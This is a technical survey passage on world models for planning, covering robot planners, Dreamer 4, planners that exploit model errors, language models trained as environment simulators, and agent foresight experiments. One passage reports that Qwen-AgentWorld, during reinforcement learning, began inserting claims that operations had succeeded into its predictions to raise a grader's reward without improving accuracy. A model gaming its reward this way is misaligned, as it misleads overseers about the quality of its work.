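V-JEPA 2-AC predicts the scene in detail, so it needs no new training for a new goal. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a team at Meta built it by adding a transition model with about 300 million parameters to a frozen video encoder. The transition model learned from under 62 hours of recordings of one type of robot arm, with no rewards or task labels. It takes the current latent state, the arm's position and an action, and predicts the next latent state.

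To plan, the system encodes a goal image and uses the cross-entropy method (CEM) to find actions whose predicted latent state is closest to the encoded goal. In the main timing test, it planned one step ahead, drawing 800 candidate actions in each of ten rounds. The robot then carried out the chosen action and planned again. A cap limited the arm's movement to about 13 centimetres per action, because larger movements were rare in the training data.

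The Meta team tested V-JEPA 2-AC in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a policy that maps images and a goal image directly to actions. Octo had been trained on more than a million recordings, and the team trained it further on the full dataset that V-JEPA 2-AC's training recordings came from.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
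|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The pick-and-place results depended on people supplying two intermediate goal images, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The system switched between goals on a fixed schedule. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. The model has to infer from the image which way the arm will move, and that is ambiguous when the robot's base is out of view.

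Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, scaled up this approach. They trained transition models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours with recorded actions. The planner received only an image of the finished task. On a real robot arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of grasping trials, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials. The pick-and-place result isn't directly comparable with V-JEPA 2-AC's, because V-JEPA 2-AC was also given intermediate images.

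Different skills required different amounts of training. In simulation, models could move the arm to a target after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, and move while holding an object after about 3 × 10²⁰. Going around an obstacle took between 10²¹ and 10²². No model trained with fewer than about 10²² operations succeeded at pushing an object towards a target. In the pushing task, the robot's start and goal positions were the same, so the planner could succeed only by predicting how the object would move.

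### Learning inside Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 uses its world model to train a policy and doesn't plan when it acts. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tests it on collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent had to learn entirely from 2,541 hours of recorded play, without practising in the game. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes an earlier version that found diamonds by playing the game for up to 100 million steps.

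Training has three phases. The system first learns an encoder and a transition model from the recordings. It then learns to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. Finally, it improves the policy on rollouts from the world model, which stays fixed during this phase.

Two design choices keep the model's predictions from depending on the goal. In the second phase, half of the training examples are stretches of play in which someone completed a task. If the transition model learned from these, it would predict success too often, so it learns only from the other half, a uniform sample of the recordings. The part of the network that predicts the next state also receives no information about the current task. Otherwise, the model could predict that a tree will fall because the task is to fell it, whatever the agent does.

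The third phase limits how far the policy can move from the recorded play. It does this with a penalty that grows as the policy's action probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy that imitates the players. This makes the policy less likely to learn behaviour that works only in parts of the model based on little data.

Across 1,000 one-hour games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and found a diamond in 0.7% of games. A policy built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Part of the difference came from the world model's features, which supported better imitation than Gemma 3's did. Imagined practice raised success further, most of all on the harder items, and made the agent faster. A fixed list of prompts led the agent towards the diamond, so it didn't have to work out the order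 of the tasks.

Hafner and colleagues also had a person try 16 tasks inside the world models, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4 and five in the best earlier model, which tended to add large structures nobody had built. However, Dreamer 4's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed by themselves.

*Dream to Remember* (2026) used imagined practice to improve a policy for a real robot. It trained a world model on six hours of a robot arm playing with objects, then used the model to adjust the policy, which had succeeded in 50% to 55% of trials. Success on three tasks rose by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points, though each figure comes from only 20 trials.

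### When search finds the model's mistakes

A planner exploits errors in the world model just as it exploits errors in a scoring network. According to Pham and Bera's *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026), the search keeps concentrating on action sequences that the model's errors make look better than they are.

Suppose the robot faces an unlocked door. It can push, which works nine times in ten, or try one of ten rarer moves that each work six times in ten. The records contain 1,000 pushes but only three attempts at each rare move. A model that estimates success rates from these counts gives a rare move a probability of 1 if all three attempts worked, which happens with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten moves is 1 − 0.784¹⁰, or about 0.91. The planner will therefore usually choose a rare move over the push, based on a predicted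 success rate of 100% when the true rate is 60%.

A longer search can make this worse. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this by running each planner once and carrying out its current plan in the simulator after every round. With DINO-WM and CEM, on a task with a wall and a door, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. By round 30, the planner was failing on 52% of the problems it had solved earlier.

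Seven of the 13 tested combinations of world model, task and planner failed on 14% to 68% of the problems they had previously solved. The other six failed on at most 8%.

In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found a similar failure with gradients. In a maze task, gradient-based planning steadily lowered the predicted distance to the goal but not the real distance. CEM showed almost no gap between the two, which they took as a sign that it is more robust to model errors. This result may be specific to the maze. Tian and colleagues found that CEM lost none of the 50 problems it solved in the maze, but lost half of those it had solved on the wall task with the same kind of model.

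The predictions themselves rarely show the problem. When a plan failed after an earlier plan had succeeded, the model had predicted success, and the final predicted state was nearly always as close to the training data as a real image would be. Measures based on the predictions were little better than chance at separating failed plans from successful ones.

### Accurate predictions and poor plans

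These failures show that a model can predict the results of recorded actions well and still misrank the actions that a planner considers. Lambert, Amos and colleagues named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

More records of first pushes would only confirm the merged door model's prediction of 0.45 and would never show that the model ranks the plans wrongly.

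The failures on the wall task had a similar cause. In the training images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving only one. The model learned both scales, and its error on held-out data looked normal. The planner then exploited the mismatch by choosing actions that were too large. Correcting the stored positions and training the model a little more raised success from 39% to 82%. With the same extra training on the original positions, success was only 42%, measured on a smaller set of problems.

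A better prediction score may not improve planning. When Tian and colleagues recalculated some internal averages in a model of a two-room world, the model's prediction error on held-out data fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but the success rate of planning with CEM went from 77% to 76%.

Prediction error can still be a useful guide to how well a model plans when it measures what matters for the task. Zholus and colleagues found that larger, better-trained models had lower error over nine-step rollouts and also planned better on simple reaching tasks. When the arm had to go around an obstacle, the relationship was weak, and a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion. These models had trained on rollouts of only two steps. After a final stage of training with ten-step rollouts and sharper images, success rose steadily with the amount of training. Because rollout length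 and image sharpness changed together, the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of longer rollouts.

### Making plans less dependent on the model's errors

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on the same problems. In the first five rows of this table, the agent makes one plan and carries it out in full.

| Method | Wall | Moving a cube | Two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM alone, 30 rounds | 39% | 64% | 77% |
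| Keep actions within the recorded range | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Stop the search early | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Penalise disagreement between five models | 61% | not tested | not tested |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| CEM alone, with replanning | 88% | 70% | 85% |
| Round-trip check, with replanning | 89% | 81% | 87% |

Penalising disagreement within an ensemble (a group of separately trained models) helped on the wall task, but models that learn from the same records can make the same mistake. In the example with rare moves, if a move succeeded in all three attempts, every model that counts successes would estimate its probability of success as 1, no matter how the attempts were resampled.

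Another approach is to penalise anything unfamiliar. The simplest version adds one success and one failure to every count. A rare move with three successes in three attempts then scores 4/5, or 0.8, while a push with 900 successes in 1,000 stays at about 0.90. The planner therefore chooses the push. Learned models need another measure of familiarity. Limiting each action to the recorded range did not rule out plans that combined ordinary actions in a sequence the model predicted badly.

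The round-trip check tests whether a plan's actions agree with the states predicted from them. A small inverse dynamics network takes each pair of successive predicted states and estimates the action that would connect them. The planner penalises a plan when its actions differ from these estimates. The models in the experiment predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five have the same overall effect, so the network estimates only the sum of the five actions. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time.

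It can also make a sound planner worse. In a maze where CEM alone solved every problem, the success rate fell from 100% to 92%, and in one block-pushing test it fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring how many solved problems a planner loses, which requires about 50 trial problems and a simulator.

An engineer can train the model on difficult inputs instead of changing the planner. Agrawal and colleagues slightly altered recorded states and actions in the direction that most increased the model's error, then trained the model to predict the original outcomes. The success rate of gradient-based planning rose from 76% to 92% in block pushing, from 80% to 96% on the wall task and from 68% to 98% in the maze. With the retrained model, gradient-based planning matched or beat CEM on all three tasks in about a tenth of the time.

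*StressDream* (2026) steers a video world model towards possible failures in the imagined rollouts used to train a policy. Recorded attempts that still succeed in these rollouts get full weight in training, and those that fail get a tenth of that weight. The resulting policy succeeded more often on a real robot than one trained with equal weight on all attempts.

Short horizons make the search smaller and limit how far prediction errors can accumulate. V-JEPA 2-AC needed to plan only one step ahead because it had intermediate images as subgoals. Without subgoals, a short horizon can rule out the right plan, such as one that starts with turning a key. A value function fixes this, but the planner then depends on that function being accurate.

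Replanning lets the agent recover from a bad plan. In the table, it raised success from 64% to 70% with the cube and from 77% to 85% in the two-room world. The larger gain on the wall task came from both replanning and stopping each search after ten rounds.

### Acting to find out

The agent can also act to reduce its uncertainty. Suppose the robot at the door can also use one of its three actions to shine a torch into the gap and see the bolt. If the door is unlocked, two pushes open it with probability 0.99. If it is locked, turning the key and pushing opens it with probability 0.9. Looking first therefore opens the door with probability 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.945, compared with 0.90 for "push, turn the key, push".

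CEM would miss this because it searches over fixed sequences. Any fixed plan that begins with the torch has two actions left and succeeds with probability 0.495 at best. Looking is useful only if the robot can choose its next action based on what it sees, so the planner has to branch on the possible observations, as tree search does.

An agent can use information to improve its world model as well as its estimate of the present state. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), Sekar and colleagues trained an agent to seek out situations where an ensemble of models made different predictions. After exploring without rewards, it did almost as well on simulated control tasks as an agent that had received rewards throughout.

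A related method is to collect data in the situations that the current policy or planner reaches. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which adds each improved policy's attempts to its world model's training data, because a fixed model fails most often in the situations that a changed policy reaches. Agrawal and colleagues ran their planner's proposals in a simulator and trained the model on the true results, which raised gradient-based planning from 68% to 88% in the maze but made no difference in block pushing or on the wall task. They concluded that the shape of the model's cost function, with its many poor stopping points, was a larger problem than missing data.

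### Planning compared with a direct policy

A direct policy chooses an action with one pass through a network, while a planner may need thousands of predictions. V-JEPA 2-AC made 8,000 one-step predictions for each action, which took 16 seconds on one graphics processor. At that rate, the 18 actions of a pick-and-place attempt take nearly five minutes. With Cosmos, a model that generates video, 800 predictions took four minutes, so each prediction took about 150 times as long and a full attempt took over an hour. RoboJEPA's largest model plans several steps ahead in a few seconds, but only by spreading the work over several processors.

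Training a policy on imagined rollouts moves most of this computation to before the agent acts. The policy in *DexWAC* (2026), a system for robot hands, improves through imagined rollouts and then acts without generating any futures. *Physical AI* points out that a planner's model errors affect the action it is about to take, whereas errors in imagined rollouts become part of the policy and value function. Correcting the model therefore helps a planner immediately, but a policy has to be trained further to benefit.

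When the goal changes, V-JEPA 2-AC needs only a new goal image. Dreamer 4's policy takes the task as an input, but it was trained on only 20 tasks, and a new task would require a reward model and more training.

A direct policy can still be better at goals its training covered well. Zholus and colleagues compared RoboJEPA with π₀-FAST and π₀.₅, two policies that follow written instructions.

| System | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
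|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Both policies did best on pick and place, the hardest task. Zholus and colleagues suggest this is because the policies were trained mostly on recordings of pick-and-place tasks, which seldom include instructions such as "lift". The planner did worse on harder tasks. The policies received their goals as text and the planner received them as images, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in results comes from planning.

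A planner can also start its search from actions that a policy proposes. RoboJEPA instead starts from uniformly random actions, which wastes predictions on movements that no sensible policy would produce. In the block-pushing experiments of Berg and colleagues, starting from a trained policy's proposals succeeded much more often than starting from random actions. A planner is worth using when a robot often gets goals that its policy was not trained on, and when its model is accurate enough to rank the actions that might achieve them.

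## Language models as predictors of what actions do

Planning is useful for an agent that books travel or writes software, because almost every user gives it a new goal. Most such agents run on a language model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Whether the model can also predict an action's effects depends on how much information its training text contained about how things change.

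### What text teaches about change

The sentence "She pushed the door, but it was locked, so she went back for the key" describes an action, the state that made it fail, and a better action. A network that learns to predict many such sentences will tend to predict "it didn't move" after text about someone pushing a locked door. Manuals, bug reports and logs of computer commands are even more useful because they often list what someone did and what happened next.

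Text is a biased record of what actions do, though. Writers seldom mention doors that open normally, so locked and stuck doors are probably more common in stories than in offices. The people in a text also have reasons for their actions, and leaving those reasons out can cause the same confounding that misled the robot trained on the staff's pushes. A language model can learn from general text that keys open locks, but not that a particular door sticks one time in ten.

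In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models can predict without special training. They gave each model the record of an agent's interaction with a text environment, along with the agent's next action, and checked whether the model could produce the environment's reply word for word. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent types commands such as "open fridge 1", Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 65% of the time with no examples and 77% with three. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 35% to 67%. Three examples can't teach a model much about how household objects behave, so most of GPT-5's improvement probably came from learning the wording of ALFWorld's replies. The scores without examples therefore understate how much the models had already learned about what actions do.

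### Training a language model as a simulator

A language model gives a probability for each token, given the text before it. If that text is the history h and an action a, multiplying the probabilities of the tokens w₁, w₂, … in the next observation o′ gives

P̂(o′ | h, a) = Π p(wᵢ | h, a, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

A language model can estimate the probability of an observation given the actions and observations before it. A transition model needs this same probability, so researchers can train a language model as a world model without changing its design. They write recorded interactions as alternating actions and observations, then train the model to assign higher probability to the observations.

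The resulting model assigns probabilities to many possible replies, but a system that keeps only the most likely reply discards this information. Suppose the robot is at a closed door with no lamp and has one action left. A push leaves the door shut with probability 0.55, so the most likely reply is "The door is closed," the same as for a turn of the key. A planner that compares only these replies can't distinguish the two actions, even though the push would open the door 45% of the time.

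Li and colleagues trained two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on recordings of GPT-4o acting in text environments. They used 40,000 episodes for each of the first three environments in the table and 70,000 for WebShop. For StableToolBench, they used a public collection of 160,000 single tool calls. The table shows the share of replies that each model predicted exactly.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Trained model, 7 billion parameters |
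|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% |
| ScienceWorld (school science) | 73% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49% | 71% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57% | 79% |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 49% |

The near-perfect scores depended on information that an agent wouldn't normally have. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the world model received a full description of the starting state, which can include the contents of closed drawers. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a world model for ALFWorld that received only what the agent had seen. It exactly predicted 99.7% of the observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. More training could improve its guesses about unopened drawers, but it couldn't reveal what a particular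 one contains.

Li and colleagues also tested long rollouts by having agents carry out whole tasks inside the trained 7-billion-parameter world model, then replaying the same actions in the real environment. Averaged over seven agents, the replays in ALFWorld succeeded 96% as often as the agents did when they acted there directly. The average was 91% in ScienceWorld and 92% in TextWorld, but only 67% in WebShop, mainly because the model had to invent search results. Supplying real search results at the start raised GPT-4o's WebShop figure from 56% to nearly 100%.

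The world model was also less reliable for agents that behaved differently from GPT-4o, whose actions it had learned from. In a smaller ScienceWorld experiment, replays by the weaker GPT-4o-mini succeeded 49% as often as its direct attempts. When the same amount of training data came from four different agents instead, the figure rose to 81%.

### Simulating real software

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, extended the method to seven kinds of environment: software tools, web search, command terminals, programming projects, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The model receives screens as structured text, not images. It learned in three stages from more than 10 million recorded interactions. In the first stage it learned to predict observations directly, and in the second to reason in writing before each prediction. The third stage used reinforcement learning,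 with most of the reward coming from another language model that graded the predictions.

The team removed training records in which a phone or computer screen didn't change, because delays usually caused these and they would teach the model to copy the previous screen. This may also remove some records of actions that really had no effect, such as a tap on a disabled button. During training, the model began to insert praise for its own output into its predictions, such as a statement that an operation had completed successfully, which raised its reward without making the predictions more accurate. The team partly countered this by basing some of the reward on fixed checks.

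On a benchmark of 2,170 real interactions, GPT-5.2 graded each prediction against the true observation. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 scored 58.3, so a general-purpose model was about as good a simulator as the specialised one. Training raised the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model's score from 54.7 to 58.7 and the smaller one's from 47.7 to 56.4.

Every model did worst on web search, where the top score was 37.8, compared with 68.5 on programming projects. Search results depend on the contents of the web, most of which a model can't infer from the conversation.

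A language model can also write a program that simulates an environment. Chu and colleagues describe a system that generates environments from code and a database, which makes their state changes more reliable than those a language model predicts as text. In *Tycho* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol plays unfamiliar grid games and has a helper write and check a program that serves as the world model for each game, with rules that anyone can read.

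### Looking ahead before acting

The simplest use of a prediction is to check a single risky action. In an example from *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a web agent about to click "Purchase" first has a world model predict the resulting page, and changes its plan if that page shows an error or an unexpected charge. Li and colleagues tested this kind of check in WebShop, where buying an item ends the task and can't be undone. The agent bought an item only if the world model predicted success, and otherwise kept shopping. With up to two checks per task, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 62%. Allowing more checks didn't always help, as GPT-4-turbo's rate was only 26% with up to 50.

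An agent can also compare several actions, looking one or more steps ahead for each. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that looking one step ahead takes little computation but is short-sighted, while the number of possible futures grows exponentially with depth. Searching more widely also gives the planner more chances to choose an action that the model wrongly rates highly. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found this in Diplomacy, a board game in which all the players move at once. When the language model serving as simulator wasn't given the other players' moves, comparing more candidate moves raised the predicted gain but not the actual gain.

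### The foresight experiment

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) removed prediction error by giving the agent an exact copy of the environment. At each turn, the agent could either act or first try an action in the copy. They tested nine models that accept images and text on four tasks: crossing a frozen lake with holes, finding a location in a simulated building, moving objects with a simulated robot arm, and solving Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

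| Model | Success without the copy | Success with the copy | Share of attempts that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | nearly 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

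Six of the nine models did worse with access to the copy, and only the two GPT-5 models improved, by one or two points on average. GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, but fell slightly in the building.

The paper's best-known figure, that some agents used simulation less than 1% of the time, comes from a separate test with questions about pictures. The simulator in that test was a video generator, not an exact copy. Five of the nine models used it for fewer than 1% of questions, and GPT-5 never used it. Having access to it made almost no difference to accuracy. The models may often have been right not to use it, because its output could only be a guess about anything the picture didn't show.

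False predictions can't explain the losses in the four tasks with an exact copy. Qian and colleagues found that agents often went in loops, kept replanning without making progress, or misread the simulated results. Requiring them to simulate before acting lowered success further. Agents that consulted the copy more also succeeded less often, perhaps partly because harder problems led them to consult it more.

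The rules of the experiment may account for some of the drop. In the procedure Qian and colleagues describe, a simulated action uses up a turn, just as a real one does. An agent that simulates every move before making it therefore has only half its turns left for acting, and could fail even if it interprets every simulation correctly. The experiment shows that these agents used accurate predictions badly when turns were limited, but not how they would have done if simulations hadn't used up turns.

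Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the much stronger models of late 2026. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) still cited the result in September as a reason to give agents another kind of help, an estimate of the present state. The *Tycho* agent uses a world model, but its instructions require it to have one built, so it doesn't show whether a newer model would look ahead without being told to.

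### Better predictions, similar plans

An agent might do better if it received predictions automatically and only when they were likely to be right. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this idea. The agent proposes an action, a language model predicts the result, and the agent sees the prediction only if the language model gave its words a high enough probability. The agent can then choose a different action. The system also stores what happened after each action and writes general rules from its mistakes. It adds both to the prompt for later predictions. None of the networks is trained further.

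Prediction improved much more than task success. With Gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model from Google, the share of observations that the system predicted exactly rose from 4% to 53% in ALFWorld and from under 1% to 52% in ScienceWorld. With a standard prompting method, the share of tasks that the agent solved within five tries rose from 24% to 26% in ALFWorld and from 44% to 52% in ScienceWorld. With GPT-5.4-mini, the system beat an agent without a world model in two of four settings and lost in the other two, and the confidence intervals overlapped in all four.

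A further test showed an even clearer gap between accuracy and success. When Zhang and colleagues erased the system's memory before each ScienceWorld episode, its accuracy with Gemma-4-26B fell from 52% to 21%. When they erased it before each new task, but let the system build up memory over its five tries at that task, the success rate fell by only about one percentage point. A wrong prediction does harm only if it changes the agent's action, and in these environments the agent can often see the result and correct its mistake.

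### Scoring the predicted results

In both of these experiments, the agent had to judge what a predicted result meant for its goal. Gao and colleagues instead used a value function for this, which estimates the probability that the agent will complete its task. At each step in ALFWorld, the agent proposed four actions, and a world model predicted the observation after each one. The value function scored the predicted states, and the agent took the action whose predicted state scored highest.

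Choosing the most common of the four proposals succeeded 56.9% of the time. Using the value function to score a language model's predictions raised this to 61.7% before the model was trained on the environment's changes and 66.4% afterwards. Scoring the real results of the four actions raised it to 70.4%, so accurate foresight added 13.5 percentage points. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, accurate foresight lowered success for most of the models tested. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that agents benefit more from predictions when a fixed procedure compares several actions and a trained value function ranks the results.

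In one ScienceWorld task, the value function helps reveal a mistake that a correct prediction of the environment's reply alone would not. The agent has to select a non-living thing with the command "focus on" and then move it into a box. If it focuses on the air, it gets an ordinary reply and the task continues, but it can't move the air into the box. The agent never succeeded in 24 continuations from that point, compared with 19 successes out of 24 after it went to the hallway instead. The value functions from three training runs gave the state after focusing on the air a score of 0.03 to 0.34, and the state after going to the hallway 0.54 to 0.80.

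### Using predictions only in training

Looking ahead at every step is slow, so Gao and colleagues also used predictions to train the agent, which then acted without predictions. They started from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and trained the agent to favour proposed actions whose predicted results scored highest. They also had the agent return to earlier points in its practice attempts and try different actions, which showed how far to trust the scores. With a similar number of real actions, success rose from 63.5% to 87.5% in ALFWorld and from 39.3% to 52.9% in ScienceWorld.

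Partial versions of the method show where these gains came from.

| Training method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO with real attempts at alternative actions | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| The same, plus scores for proposed actions without predicting their results | 84.4% | 46.1% |
| The same, but with scores based on predicted results | 88.4% | 47.2% |
| Full method, which also uses predictions to train the value function | 87.5% | 52.9% |

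In ALFWorld, most of the gain came when the agent actually tried alternative actions, which needs no world model. Scoring actions directly did nearly as well as predicting their results first, and the small differences between the two could be due to chance. Prediction helped most clearly in ScienceWorld, where using it to train the value function as well added almost six points. The full method needed 2.7 to 3.8 times as much processor time as PPO, so it makes most sense where real actions are slow or expensive.

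The Qwen Team trained agents entirely inside its simulator, then tested them on real tasks. For tasks that required software tools, this training helped little at first. On one benchmark, success fell from 32.4% to 31.5%. It rose to 36.1% when the simulator also received a summary of the hidden state, such as the contents of databases, and instructions to introduce particular errors and withhold some results. The team added the summary and the instructions at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

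For web search, the simulator invented fictional worlds, so the agent couldn't answer from memory and had to search. When a smaller agent practiced in these worlds, its score for collecting facts on the real web rose from 34 to 50 out of 100. Training with a live search engine for the same number of steps raised it to 46. The simulated search results were designed to give only partial answers. The agent that trained on them learned to open pages and read them, while the agent that trained on the live engine learned to skip that step. A simulator can be useful for practice even when its facts are false, as long as its responses to the agent's actions require the skills needed for the real task.

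The team also trained the agent's own language model to predict observations. With no further training in how to act, the agent improved its success rate from 33% to 40% on a benchmark of terminal tasks and from 64% to 68% on a benchmark of software repairs. One terminal task was to set up a mailing list on a mail server that kept rejecting the list's address. Before the training, the model wrongly predicted that changing the server's routing would be enough, and it ran out of time. Afterwards, it predicted that the server would reject unknown addresses before checking the routing, and it fixed the list of addresses instead.

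After the training, 78% of the predictions the model wrote down during terminal tasks were correct, up from 70%. The Qwen Team regards this as direct evidence that better prediction caused the better results. But the training also exercised general reasoning and the handling of long documents, and the team compared the model only with the version from before the training. A model trained for as long on another kind of reasoning might also have improved.

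*Internalizing the Future* (2026) proposes a related method in which the agent learns to predict the consequences of a plan as part of its reasoning, without a separate simulator.

### LeCun's case and the replies

LeCun's 2022 position paper also argued that making language models larger would not be enough. In its proposed architecture, an agent compares how good the predicted outcomes of different actions are before it acts. A language model produces one token after another, which doesn't require such a comparison. LeCun also holds that text leaves out much of what people know about the physical world, because they learn it by seeing and doing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* reports that a growing number of researchers consider the language-model approach a dead end.

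In talks since 2023, LeCun has added an argument that errors compound in a long answer, as they can in a long rollout. If each token has an independent probability e of taking an answer off course, and the answer can't recover, then an answer of n tokens is acceptable with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, a 1,000-token answer is acceptable 37% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time.

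Models that reason in writing often go back over what they have written, which weakens the assumption that an answer can't recover from a mistake. In 129 predictions by the Qwen-AgentWorld model, the Qwen Team counted 1,347 places where the model wrote "Wait!" and re-examined something, or about ten per prediction. An agent also sees the real result of each action before it chooses the next one, so a mistake it notices need not spoil the rest of the task.

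The argument about search applies to a language model that answers straight away, but engineers can build a planner out of language models. In the system of Gao and colleagues, one network proposes actions, another predicts their results and a third scores them. All three are versions of the same 4-billion-parameter language model, each with its own small set of trained additions. This separates prediction from judgement, as LeCun asked. The Qwen Team cites LeCun's architecture as a precedent for combining a world model with an agent. These systems support LeCun's view that an agent benefits from a world model, but count against the view that a language model can't serve as one.

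The Qwen Team also cites the theorem of Richens and colleagues to argue that an agent able to predict the environment's response should, in principle, do no worse than one that can't. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent will use a prediction well, and most of the agents that Qian and colleagues tested did worse when perfect predictions were available.

LeCun's point about the physical world is harder to test with these experiments. Language models predicted poorly when the answer depended on the contents of a closed drawer or an unseen web page, but a model trained on video would lack that information too. Text environments also simplify the physical world. In ALFWorld, opening a drawer is a single command with a fixed result, so a model never has to predict how hard to pull or whether the drawer will stick. High scores there are weak evidence that a language model could guide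 a robot's hand.

### Long tasks at the end of 2026

If language models could not plan at all, agents built on them should fail at long tasks with many dependent steps. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often the company's agents completed its researchers' tasks without help.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
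| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures allow a rough check of the argument about errors. If every hour of work carried the same independent risk of a fatal mistake, doubling the length of a task would square its success rate. October's 46% would fall to 21% and March's 23% to 5%, but the actual rates for the longer tasks were 35% and 13%, a much smaller drop. Some of the difference may come from averaging over easy and hard kinds of task, or from researchers delegating only the long tasks that suited the agents. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise since March.

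In OpenAI's breakdown by type of work, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents also struggled with planning experiments and with research judgement. High-level planning was rare among the tasks that agents worked on in OpenAI's September report, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This reflects what researchers asked agents to do, which may differ from what the agents could have done.

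An agent that completes half a day's work has to put many steps in a workable order and adjust when one fails, so the results are strong evidence against the claim that systems built on language models cannot plan. OpenAI also trains its models with reinforcement learning, and its agents can run code, so the results don't show that predicting text is enough for this ability.

The results also don't show how the agents complete the tasks. An agent might predict the effects of several actions and compare them, or it might follow routines learned in training. It might also write a plan, run a command, read the error message and try again. Brooks's robots relied on feedback from the world in much the same way. Trial and error needs little foresight here, because most mistakes in a test copy of a program are easy to undo. An agent that works this way could finish a long programming task without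 being able to predict well what would happen if it deleted a customer's records or sent a payment.

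## Testing whether a system has learned how states change

Researchers also directly test how well an agent can predict what different actions would do, because neither success on long tasks nor a low average prediction error shows this. A probe shows whether an observer can read a state from a network's internal activity, and editing that activity shows whether the network uses what the probe reads. Long continuations show whether the network's transitions describe one consistent environment. Tasks that training did not cover show whether the knowledge carries over to new problems.

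### Reading a board out of a network

The best-known probing experiment used Othello, a game on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc turns over any line of the opponent's discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the moves from 20 million games of random legal play. The model never received the board or the rules. After training, only about one in 10,000 of its predicted moves was illegal.

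The network could have done this by tracking the board or by learning many patterns in lists of moves. To find out which, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to predict from the network's activity after each move whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the activity, was wrong about a fifth of the time. A probe with an extra layer was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

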